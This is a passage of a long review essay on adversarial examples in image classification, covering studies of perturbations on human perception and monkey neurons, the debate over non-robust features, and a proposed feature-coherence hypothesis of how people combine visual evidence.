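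A monkey may still see the right object even if its neurons are sensitive to adversarial changes in the image. Guo and colleagues call it an apparent paradox that perception seems so robust when the neurons underlying it are not. They suggest that either object recognition is less robust than people think, or the brain corrects such errors by combining the responses of many neurons or at a later stage of processing.

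### Perturbations that change what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the same idea on people's judgments. They designed perturbations with four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern afterwards to interrupt processing, then had unlimited time to choose among dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

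*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* focuses on L2 budgets up to 30, because random noise of that size hardly affects people. According to the published version's supplement, people made errors on 13.4% of images with such noise and 11.6% of clean ones. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance.

In the first experiment, the perturbation only had to move the image away from its starting category. When the network trained with a budget of 3 made perturbations with a budget of 30, about 90% of people's reports no longer named the starting category. Perturbations from the ordinary network had very little effect on people at the same budget. For a given budget, the networks trained with budgets of 1 and 10 made weaker perturbations than the one trained with 3.

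In the second experiment, the researchers aimed each perturbation at a category chosen beforehand. At a budget of 30, people picked that category 60% of the time, where chance is about 11%. As a baseline, the researchers blended the starting image with a random photograph of the target category, up to the same budget, and this had no effect on people's choices. The perturbations also worked on photographs from other sources, including the researchers' own, with success rates of 51% and 55%. When the starting image was random noise, the rate was 70%.

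These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people will categorize an image the same way after any change as small as harmless noise. They also support the missing-gradient argument, because only the network guiding the search changed, while the budget and the task stayed the same. Someone who tested only the ordinary network would have concluded that people resist adversarial changes at this budget.

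People were still more robust than the networks. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second adversarially trained network that had not guided the attack. Some of that gap may arise because the guiding network's category borders differ from people's, and a better guide might find smaller perturbations that work. Reznik and colleagues point out that perturbations can transfer between two systems that correspond only partly, so an attack that works on people does not show that the guide's borders match theirs. On their controversial stimuli, 17 robust networks not used to make the images agreed with a typical participant 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

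### An attack or an edit

It is less clear that these images are adversarial examples. An L2 budget of 30 lets someone change a 35-by-35-pixel patch by half the full brightness range, enough to draw a small animal. Guo and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that above a budget of about 20, an attacker can change what people see just by pasting in the target object, with no model of the brain. Blending in a whole photograph is a weaker comparison than pasting because it spreads the budget over the entire picture, so at a budget of 30 the second photograph is only faintly visible.

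The viewers' behavior also suggests that the pictures really changed. In the supplement, disruption with a budget of 20 was about the same at every viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds. If people were making hasty mistakes, longer viewing should have helped. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed a perturbation at two categories at once, such as frog and bird, it often combined features of both in a way people could recognise. These perturbations evidently contain parts and textures that people use to identify animals.

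On the other hand, much of the original picture survives, and participants had no way to report "a dog altered to look like a bird". Their answers show which of nine labels fitted best, so some of the images may have looked like both animals or like neither. Asking people to describe the pictures freely, without a time limit, would help to separate these cases. (The same uncertainty affects smaller budgets on tiny pictures, since people also mislabel some strongly attacked CIFAR-10 images.)

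Most of these images are probably better described as very efficient edits. The limit on the perturbation, an L2 norm of 30, is too large to guarantee that the depicted object stayed the same, and most viewers say it changed. They also do not refute the crocodile conjecture. Changing every value by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 3.9, so the limit is nearly eight times what the conjecture allows. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that every image has such a perturbation nearby, or that people can be made to see every category. They also leave open how much the effective perturbations differ from person to person.

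### Faces and monkey neurons

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, had earlier tried to make people mistake human faces for monkey faces. They fitted a network to the responses of 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey, then altered human faces until the network predicted the neural response to a monkey face. People saw the altered faces for at least a second and chose between "human" and "monkey". With the largest alterations allowed, they answered "monkey" 64% of the time. Alterations designed to fool 14 ordinary networks at once had essentially no effect.

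The neurons themselves were harder to fool. The researchers recorded from two monkeys and trained a program to tell human from monkey faces using only the neural responses, with about 98% accuracy. The program classified at most 21% of the altered human faces as monkeys, a rate reached with alterations from a network trained to translate human faces into monkey faces. Turning the same alterations upside down still gave 16%, so the result depended little on their exact placement.

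The reverse direction was easier, and so was turning noise into a face. But the best method there was to blend in a real face of the target kind, which led people to choose the target 77% and 94% of the time. Blending a face into noise hardly counts as deception, because the picture then contains a face.

Yuan and colleagues also measured how large a change had to be to succeed half the time. For human faces, the threshold was a mean squared difference of 750 for people and 2.1 for networks. For monkey faces, it was 550 for people and 4.3 for networks. Squaring exaggerates the gap. Measured by the L2 norm, people needed changes about 19 times as large for human faces and 11 times as large for monkey faces. The researchers warn that the comparison also favours people because optimising an image against a network is much easier.

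Studies of human resistance use very different perturbation budgets, so the table puts them on one scale. It assumes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. The last column gives the size of the change if it were spread evenly over all pixel values.

| Change | L2 norm | Levels per value, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on neurons by Guo and colleagues | 1 to 10 | 0.7 to 7 |
| Most that the crocodile conjecture allows | 3.9 | 2.6 |
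| Altered faces in Yuan and colleagues | 21 to 43 | 14 to 28 |
| Main results of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | 30 | 20 |
| Most allowed in Elsayed and colleagues' main test | 49 | 32 |
| Typical distance between two photographs | 130 | 85 |

The 60%, 64% and 90% success rates with people all come from changes larger than 20, a size at which pasting in an object would also work. So far, only the neurons have shown large effects from changes of the size researchers normally use against networks.

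Newer work on monkeys sharpens the contrast between neurons and perception. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tried to raise the activity of chosen sites in the inferior temporal cortex while leaving neighbouring sites alone. They recorded about ten sites at a time in three monkeys, fitted an adversarially trained network overnight, and showed the monkeys perturbed photographs the next day. The intended shift averaged 2.7 times the standard deviation of the sites' responses to ordinary photographs, about two and a half times the unintended shift in other directions. One site that fired between 54 and 294 times per second for ordinary photographs averaged 514 for the perturbed ones.

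The researchers describe these perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but they did not test whether the monkeys, or people, saw anything different. They suggest that many patterns of activity in this area may accompany much the same perception. In that case, an attacker could steer the neurons without fooling the viewer. A behavioral test with the same images would be more informative than further recordings, because an adversarial example is defined by the label the viewer gives.

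### Illusions, hybrids and ambiguous pictures

Optical illusions seem to be obvious counterexamples, since they show that people make systematic visual mistakes. The online essay *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* argues that they are adversarial inputs to the brain. On this account, the visual system learns assumptions that suit the real world, and an illusion is a stimulus that breaks one of them.

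Wichmann and Geirhos reply that illusions depend on very particular arrangements, such as the notched discs that make people see a triangle that isn't there, whereas attacks on networks work on arbitrary photographs. A reader of the essay adds in a comment that attacks can produce almost any wrong label, while illusions produce a small set of errors that people can understand and usually notice. The essay's defenders answer that illusions vary from person to person, much as attacks vary from model to model. The similarity is real, but illusions still do not meet the strict definition, which requires a small change to an ordinary image that produces a new label. Many illusions would qualify under the looser definition of Gilmer and colleagues, which covers any input designed to cause a mistake.

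With an illusion, unlike a perturbed photograph, a measurement can show that people are wrong. In a well-known picture of a checkerboard, two squares have exactly the same shade of grey, but one looks lighter because it seems to lie in the shadow of a cylinder. Even so, the correct answer depends on whether the question is about the picture or the board it depicts. As noted in the discussion below the essay, if the scene were real, moving the cylinder would reveal two squares of different colours, so people are right about the board.

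Hybrid images combine the coarse shapes of one picture with the fine detail of another, so that people typically see one from far away and the other from close up. They do not qualify as adversarial examples, because both pictures are present and the label changes when the viewer moves, while the image stays the same. Ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that looks like both a duck and a rabbit, do not qualify because they have no single agreed label. Difficult photographs do not qualify either, because nobody has perturbed them, although one popular collection of them is called "Natural Adversarial Examples".

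A picture made ambiguous by a perturbation is a harder case. Elsayed and colleagues published a photograph of a cat that they had altered to also resemble a dog. Wichmann and Geirhos class it with the ambiguous images, but it began as an ordinary photograph of a cat, and the change was far smaller than the difference between two photographs. It meets the first requirement, the second if the limit on the perturbation's size is high enough, and the third for viewers who now say "dog". Whether it meets the fourth depends on whether a picture of a cat with some dog features is still only a picture of a cat.

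## Predictive features that people do not use

If an attack changes a network's answer from "banana" to "crocodile" but doesn't change a person's answer, it has presumably altered something that the network uses and the person doesn't. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this is often a real regularity in photographs. It helps to tell classes apart in new images too, but it is so faint that a small perturbation can reverse it. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, whether that is an animal's ears or a faint texture.

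### Useful but fragile

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. They scale a feature's value, f(x), so that its average over all images x is zero. The feature is useful if that value tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful even when an attacker picks the worst perturbation δ within the budget for each image:

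average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary images but stops being reliable when an attacker alters the image. Whether a feature counts as non-robust depends on how much the attacker is allowed to change the image. The definition does not mention people, so the claim that people cannot understand or use such features needs separate evidence.

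An invented example shows why an accurate classifier would rely on fragile evidence. Suppose measurement A averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. Measurement B averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is just 0.05. B separates cats from dogs better, because its averages lie two standard deviations from the midpoint and A's lie only one. If the two vary independently along bell curves, the most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its cat average divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 40. The classifier adds the weighted measurements and answers "cat" if the total is positive. A typical cat scores 5, with 1 point from A and 4 from B.

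Suppose an attacker shifts each measurement by 0.2. A falls from 1 to 0.8 and B from 0.1 to −0.1, so the total becomes 0.8 − 4 = −3.2 and the classifier outputs "dog". Someone who judged by A alone would mislabel about 16% of ordinary animals, compared with about 1% for the classifier, but the attack would raise that person's error rate only to about 21%.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this model. They prove that adversarial training makes the classifier act as if every measurement were noisier than it is, which reduces the weight on B far more than the weight on A. This makes the classifier more robust, and would explain why adversarially trained networks lose accuracy on ordinary images.

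### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that a person would consider mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. They chose a target class for each training image and perturbed the image until the network gave it that label.
3. They replaced the correct label with the target, so that a slightly perturbed dog might now carry the label "frog".
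4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

The L2 limit on each perturbation was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for a set of ImageNet animals grouped into nine classes. Spread evenly across an image, either limit changes each pixel value by about 2 out of 255, so a perturbed image of a dog still looked like a dog.

In one version the targets were random, so the visible features barely helped predict the new labels. In another, each class had a fixed target, so every dog was labeled "frog". The visible features were then misleading, because a network could do well in training by learning to label things that look like dogs as frogs, but it would then get the test photographs wrong.

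| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Nine animal classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network trained with fixed targets had never seen a correctly labelled image, yet it was right more than 40% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations towards "frog" must have contained something that also occurs in real photographs of frogs.

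Ilyas and colleagues also tried to filter the fragile features out. To make each new image, they altered an unrelated image until it and a chosen training image produced similar activations in an adversarially trained network, in the layer before the class scores. Ordinary training on the new CIFAR-10 images gave 85.4% accuracy, and 48.2% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25. On the original images, robust accuracy at the same budget was 4.5% with ordinary training and 82.5% with adversarial training. Changing the images while keeping ordinary training reduced the vulnerability, so the training images account for part of it.

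Shared non-robust features could also explain transfer. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

### Leaks and bugs

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a perturbation towards "cat" may also make an image very slightly more cat-like in its robust features. With random targets, nothing else in the images systematically contradicts this trace, so a new network could learn from it. Goh trained a linear model on ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images. That is a lower bound on the leak, because a more complex model might extract more. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is the result for the ImageNet animals, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. With fixed targets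 the same method gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% total for fixed targets is therefore much better evidence for useful non-robust features than the 63.3% for random targets.

The definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers features whose fragile part predicts nothing. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes one, which mixes a robust, useful component with a fragile, worthless one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) but argued that such mixtures could not have produced their results. They reasoned that an attack would reverse only the worthless part, leaving the useful part attached to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on real photographs.

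*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that a perturbation can fool a network without containing any useful feature. Nakkiran designed each perturbation so that one network would assign the image to a target class while ten similar networks would still classify it correctly. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the network they were designed to fool 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

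He then repeated the fixed-target experiment. A new network trained on images with PGD perturbations labeled 23.7% of test images correctly. A network trained on images with his perturbations labeled only 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog. It had learned from the visible content of the training images, because his perturbations contained no predictive features.

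Nakkiran also built a task whose data contained no fragile regularity. The images were all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of them had the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. When a deep network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 could make it misclassify almost every test image. The same network was robust if training stopped early. Nakkiran's explanation is that memorising the wrong labels forces the network's output to change very steeply between similar images.

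Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, despite what their title might suggest. They had claimed that adversarial examples would remain even if the bugs were removed. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other models and that models trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images, as one would expect if other attacks transfer because models share features.

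In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network on unmodified images whose labels were all wrong, and it too did better than chance on ordinary test images. He regards the original experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that features pass from one model to another. In their example, a model calls a horse on grass a "frog" because of the green background, and a new model trained on that mistake can learn to associate green with frogs. But this helps on ordinary test images only if green does predict frogs, so Wallace's result changes how the experiment is described more than what it shows.

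### How the claim has held up

After both sides accepted that attacks can exploit either kind of weakness, it was still unclear how often they exploit each. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* by testing each successful attack on four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. If the four networks responded to the perturbed image as they would to a real change of class, Crawford and colleagues counted the attack as using features of the data. If the networks hardly responded, they counted it as exploiting a bug in the original network.

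Bugs made up a sizeable share of the attacks at very small budgets, and features dominated at larger ones. The two kinds also behaved differently when the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images. Ordinary PGD attacks kept their false label 95% of the time, while attacks designed not to transfer kept it 4% of the time and usually reverted to the correct label. This supports the distinction, although networks of one design may share peculiarities that have little to do with the objects. (Another proposed cause is superposition, as in the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).)

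Li, Wang and colleagues (2023, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*) tested whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They used the approach of Ilyas and colleagues to make images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then trained networks on these images without labels, for example by having them restore noisy or partly hidden images, and added a simple classifier to each network to measure how much it had learned. On a set of small ImageNet-style photographs, ordinary supervised training on the non-robust images kept 65% of the accuracy achieved with the full images. Training to remove noise kept only 14% with the non-robust images, compared with 86% with the robust ones.

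Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. But they extracted the features from supervised networks, so other learning methods might have fragile features of their own that this test would miss. The filtering experiment has held up much less well than the mislabelling experiment. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on its supposedly robust images were not robust to stronger attacks. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this at an L∞ budget of 8/255, where training on such images gave a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. By their measure, the "robust" images still contained non-robust features.

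The basic finding also extends beyond photographs of animals and vehicles. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the mislabelling experiment on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026). Training on the perturbed images alone gave 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. They chose targets at random, so part of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described.

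Mouton and colleagues then tested the features under changes not designed by an attacker, such as blur, noise and altered contrast. On the original tissue slides, an ordinary network scored 89% and an adversarially trained one 76%. On the degraded slides, the ordinary network scored 25% and the adversarially trained one 46%. Non-robust features can cause errors even on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of standard test images on which robust models do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary models' errors to non-robust features. A feature can therefore be predictive but unreliable, which is one possible reason for a visual system to ignore it.

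### Familiar shapes in the noise

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that perturbations contain features people can recognize, even though a perturbation made for one network looks like static and seems to reflect something alien. For each of 200 photographs, they computed perturbations with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. They then averaged all 2,700 perturbations, which tended to cancel out whatever was peculiar to one network.

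The averaged perturbations showed recognisable outlines, such as a shark or a frog. Forty-eight people each viewed a quarter of them, with the contrast increased, and picked a class for each from a list of 20. They were right about 81% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing, after the researchers dropped the best and worst scores in each group. Averaging also made the attacks stronger. When every pixel value moved by 0.02, or about five levels, perturbations from a single network reduced the accuracy of four test networks from 82% to 63%, and the averaged ones reduced it to 13%. Changing only the object's area still reduced accuracy to between 32% and 37%, while changing only the background left it above 60%.

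These attacks had no target class, and the object people recognised was the one in the original photograph. The perturbation was a faint negative of the shark, which lowered the contrast of the parts that identify it. So the networks were relying at least partly on the shark. When attacks had a target, Menn and colleagues more often saw features of the new class appear. A person still sees a shark in the attacked photograph because its contrast is only slightly lower. People may therefore be using the same features as the network, but be less sensitive to small changes in them.

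Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are small pieces of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, rather than accidents of the dataset unrelated to anything a person would recognise. To test this, they trained networks on perturbed, relabelled images in which only non-robust features were useful, then tested the networks on images altered so that only robust features were useful. A network that had learned only accidents of the dataset should do no better than chance.

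With fixed targets, the networks scored 22% to 25% on nine ImageNet animal classes, where chance is 11%. On CIFAR-10, they scored only 11% to 14%, where chance is 10%, excluding a control set made with an ordinary network. Springer and colleagues argue that even these scores are meaningful, because the visible features favored wrong answers. However, the test images were made by the same filtering method that, according to Crawford and colleagues, leaves non-robust features behind, which could explain scores slightly above chance. The whisker hypothesis is plausible, but this experiment does not establish how many fragile features fit it.

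### Coarse and fine detail

Another way to compare the evidence people and networks use is by its level of detail. Any image can be broken down into patterns of light and dark stripes. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles it has across the image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail. An octave is a doubling of frequency.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, added noise to grey, low-contrast photographs within a spatial-frequency band one octave wide. Fourteen people, who had no time limit, and 76 networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. For each of seven bands, the researchers measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. The less noise this took, the more sensitive recognition was to that band. They then fitted a bell curve to the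 seven results and took its width at half its height as the observer's bandwidth.

People's bandwidth was 1.00 octave, about the same as in earlier experiments with letters and striped patterns. The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a network built on self-attention, to 5.98, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Networks therefore made errors on noise that was too coarse or too fine to affect people. This fits the idea that networks respond to signals that people do not use, and it lets researchers measure which spatial frequencies those signals occupy.

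The narrow band that people use doesn't explain their resistance to attacks. If it did, networks with narrower bands should be more robust, and Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the band might help. But among the adversarially trained networks they tested, the more robust ones had wider bands. Noise can also disrupt a network in a band that gives it no useful evidence, so a wide band doesn't prove that the network has found predictive features there.

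### Real properties or artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether non-robust features are real properties of objects if they predict labels in new photographs. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he argues that researchers have wrongly treated signal and noise as the only options. A pattern can also be an artefact, which the instrument produces when it interacts with the world. A lens flare in a photograph reliably shows where the light was, but the flare was not in the scene. On sunny days, Buckner used to get a visual migraine when he cycled through a particular forest in Germany, and the shimmering in his vision predicted the forest perfectly without being a feature of it.

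By contrast, he describes birds with an extra type of colour receptor, which see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. Those contrasts are as real as the colours we see. Non-robust features might be like the plumage or like the flare, and we cannot tell which from high test accuracy, since both are predictive.

Buckner suggests looking for the same feature with very different methods, because an artefact of one method should disappear under another. By this standard, the results of Li and colleagues count against many of the features that supervised networks find, though only within the limits of their test. He also suggests intervening to see what changes. Treating the migraine would not change the forest, whereas changing the colour of a surface changes how much heat it absorbs. In images, this test distinguishes whiskers, which are part of the cat, from a pattern that a particular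 camera or file format leaves in pictures of cats.

He connects the question to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet nobody expects blue emeralds. W. V. Quine answered that evolution made us notice the similarities that had helped our ancestors survive. That would explain why people find some features natural and miss others, but it does not show that the missed features are unreal or useless.

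### Why people would ignore useful evidence

A perturbation that changes only features people do not use cannot change their answers, even if they can see it. This would explain how people give the right label without noticing any attack, and why attacks transfer more easily between networks than from networks to people. It does not explain why people do not use these features even though they are predictive.

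People may be unable to see these predictive features, but that can only partly explain why they don't use them, since people respond slightly even to perturbations of two pixel levels. People may also never have learned to rely on such features. Human vision has to work in rain, at dusk and at a distance, and the features that Mouton and colleagues studied failed badly when the images were degraded. Ignoring such features could be worthwhile despite the loss of accuracy on clean, well-lit photographs.

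Neither reason explains the shark or the whiskers. People can see whiskers and treat them as evidence of a cat. If networks use the same evidence but an attack fools only them, people and networks must differ in how strongly they respond to small changes or in how they combine evidence. In the formal model of Ilyas and colleagues, the classifier adds up its weighted features, so enough small changes can outweigh the evidence from an intact animal. The researchers trained and tested only networks, so their experiments cannot show whether people add up evidence in the same way.

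## The hypothesis that people need a concept's features to occur together

People and networks may use the same evidence but combine it differently. According to the feature-coherence hypothesis, a person accepts that an image shows a concept only if enough of the features that normally occur together in the concept's instances are present in a natural arrangement. One or two features, however vivid, are not enough. A classifier, on this view, mostly adds up the evidence for each label, regardless of whether the features occur together.

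When a network labels a perturbed photograph of bananas "crocodile", people still see bananas because the features of bananas occur together in the photograph and those of a crocodile do not. People see nothing in particular in a fooling image because no concept's features occur together in it.

"Feature coherence" is not a standard name for this idea, and nobody seems to have published the whole argument under that name. Psychologists who studied how people form categories stated some parts of the argument decades before anyone attacked a deep network, and researchers who study adversarial attacks stated others.

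Under this hypothesis, people need enough of a concept's features to occur together, but not all of them. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, summarise evidence that most everyday concepts have characteristic features but no defining ones. Flying is characteristic of birds, for example, but someone who required every characteristic feature would have to deny that penguins, which can't fly, are birds.

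### Four premises

The argument rests on four premises, each of which an observation could refute.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. A concept's features occur together in natural images. | Images with about half of a concept's features are as common as images with nearly all or nearly none. |
| 2. An adversarial image supplies evidence for the target label without that joint pattern. | Inside the network, successful attacks produce the same combination of features as real photographs of the target. |
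| 3. People respond to the joint pattern. | People give the same answers when an experimenter scatters or mismatches the features but keeps the total evidence constant. |
| 4. Classifiers mostly sum the evidence. | The effect of two features on a class score depends strongly on whether they appear together and in the right places. |

The first premise comes from the psychologist Rosch and her colleagues (1976), who argued that the world has structure because its attributes do not occur independently. For example, a creature with feathers is more likely to have wings than a creature with fur. This claim is about objects, and it holds less well for images, because photographs often show only part of an object. Furniture may block the view, the photographer may crop the picture, and a cat seen from behind has no visible face.

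Nguyen and colleagues came close to the second premise when they observed that a fooling image needs only the features that distinguish a class. Stevinson and colleagues said more directly that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces. Whether attacks usually do this depends on what happens inside the network. In *Analysing Adversarial Attacks with Linear Probing*, for example, a network's internal signal for an oval shape disappeared as an attack changed its answer from "lemon" to "tomato". This looks more like a consistent change from one object to another than the addition of an isolated tomato feature.

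Support for the third premise comes from Medin and Schaffer, who proposed that people classify a new item by comparing it with remembered examples. For each example, the item's similarity on each property, such as colour or shape, is a number between 0 and 1. These numbers are multiplied to give its similarity to that example, and the results for all the examples are added. Suppose a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0.3. An item that differs from one remembered example in one property and from another in three scores 0.3 + 0.3³ = 0.327. An item that differs from both in two properties scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Each item has four mismatches in total, so a rule that counted mismatches would rate them equally. Multiplying gives a higher score to the item that nearly matches one remembered combination of properties. In four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, this rule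 predicted people's choices better than additive rules did.

Medin, Altom and colleagues (1982) later taught people about fictitious diseases using case studies in which some symptoms went together. When asked which of two new patients was more likely to have the disease, people tended to choose the one whose symptoms preserved the correlation, even if that patient had fewer typical symptoms. Later experiments have given mixed results on how much people use correlations within a category. In most such studies, people also learned about a handful of clearly stated features, which is very different from recognising a cat at a glance. Visual anagrams, which are pictures that show something different when turned, involve vision more directly. *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* (Boger and Firestone, 2026) uses them to study how people perceive living things.

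The fourth premise resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, in which many small changes add up to a large one. Nguyen and colleagues found a more visible sign of it in their fooling images, many of which repeat one element. When they removed some copies, the network often became slightly less confident. Earlier work had produced images covered in fox ears. No photograph of a fox looks like that, so a network that had learned the overall structure of a fox should lose confidence as the ears multiply. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues likewise argue in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) that people use both local texture and the configuration of parts, while current models rely mainly on texture.

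The premise is that a network's inner layers do little to check whether a concept's features occur together. It does not require the network to be additive all the way from pixels to label. The inner layers are nonlinear, so a unit there could respond only to two ears above a snout. If every input to the last layer were a detector of this kind for a whole object, adding them up would do little harm. How much the inner layers check could differ between networks.

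### A concept with ten features

An invented example shows the benefit and drawback of requiring a concept's features to occur together. Suppose a concept has ten features. Every natural image of a member shows 8 to 10 of them, and every other natural image shows 0 to 2. One rule accepts an image as a member if it has at least 5 features and rejects it otherwise. A stricter rule accepts images with 8 or more, rejects those with 2 or fewer, and classifies the rest as uncertain.

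Both rules classify every natural image correctly, because no natural image has between 3 and 7 features. Ordinary training therefore doesn't determine which rule a model learns. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about deep networks, which can represent functions that resist attack, although standard training doesn't require them to learn one.

An attacker's costs differ, however.

| Attacker's aim | Rule that accepts at 5 | Rule that accepts at 8 |
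|---|---|---|
| Turn a non-member with 2 features into an accepted "member" | Add 3 | Add 6 |
| Make the rule uncertain about that non-member | Impossible | Add 1 |
| Make the rule reject a member with 8 features | Remove 4 | Remove 6 |
| Make the rule uncertain about that member | Impossible | Remove 1 |

The stricter rule makes it harder for an attacker to cause a wrong answer, but very easy to cause indecision. This benefits a system that can ask a person for help, but may not benefit a car that must decide whether to brake.

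Doubling the number of features less than doubles the size of the perturbation. Suppose the features occupy separate parts of the image and adding each one takes a change with an L2 norm of d. Three features then take √3 × d, about 1.7d, and six take √6 × d, about 2.4d, which is only 41% more. Under the L∞ norm, six features take no larger a perturbation than three, because only the largest single change counts. Requiring features to occur together would increase the perturbation much more if the missing features had to occupy the same pixels as the original object, or if each had to be strong before it counted.

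The stricter rule also performs worse on partly hidden objects. If a member has all ten features and a sofa hides five of them, the lenient rule still accepts it, but the stricter rule gives an uncertain result.

This example leaves out part of the hypothesis because both rules only count features. In a real network, features vary in strength, so a sum of 8 is easier to reach than a count of 8. Two features at normal strength and a third at six times normal strength add up to 8, but the count is only three. The repeated fox ears work through a similar weakness. Counting also ignores arrangement, so a jumbled image with all ten features would pass both rules.

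A weighted sum cannot capture some relations between features. One example is a rule that accepts animals with both feathers and wings, accepts animals with neither, and rejects animals with just one of the two. If feathers add a to the score, wings add b, and the rule accepts any score of at least T, then accepting animals with neither feature requires T to be no greater than 0. Accepting animals with both requires a + b to be at least T, and since T is not positive, a + b is also at least 2T. So a and b cannot both be below T, and the rule must accept animals with only feathers, animals with only wings, or both kinds. Waldmann, Holyoak and Fratianne (1995) describe the same problem with the answers reversed. The last layer cannot solve it alone, but intermediate layers can by creating a unit for the combination.

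A unit can also respond to the whole combination directly. Goodfellow and colleagues mention that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern, are less vulnerable to attack. In the usual version, a unit's response is the product of the similarities between the input and the stored pattern on each input dimension, much as in Medin and Schaffer's rule.

### Hard cases

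The hypothesis has very little to explain when a perturbation is too faint to see. Someone looking at the attacked bananas sees no crocodile features, and so has none to reject for appearing without the others. The bananas' own features still occur together, as the hypothesis requires, but this would be equally true if people resisted the attack for some other reason.

The second premise fits some attacks poorly, because they do not add evidence for the new label in any obvious sense. The averaged perturbations of Menn and colleagues, for example, mainly weakened the object already in the photograph. One of them changed a network's answer for a tree frog from the correct label, at 87.5% confidence, to "African chameleon", at 81%. The chameleon may have been the next best answer.

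People's slight responses to perturbations are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the hypothesis. In the experiment in which neither answer was correct, Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations pushed people's choices towards the target. If incomplete evidence only made people uncertain, it should not have pushed them either way. People also responded fastest to the groups of images that showed the strongest bias, whereas uncertain people should hesitate, although there were only three groups. It is reasonable to defend the hypothesis by arguing that coherence determines what people accept, while a forced choice shows only which way they lean. But this defence makes the hypothesis harder to test with forced choices.

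A half-hidden cat is a harder problem, because people usually say "cat" without hesitation. The natural fix is to distinguish missing features from hidden ones. If a sofa hides a cat's back legs, not seeing them is no evidence against a cat. In the ten-feature example, the stricter rule could accept an image if at least 80% of the features that could be visible are present. A cat with five features hidden and the other five visible would then pass.

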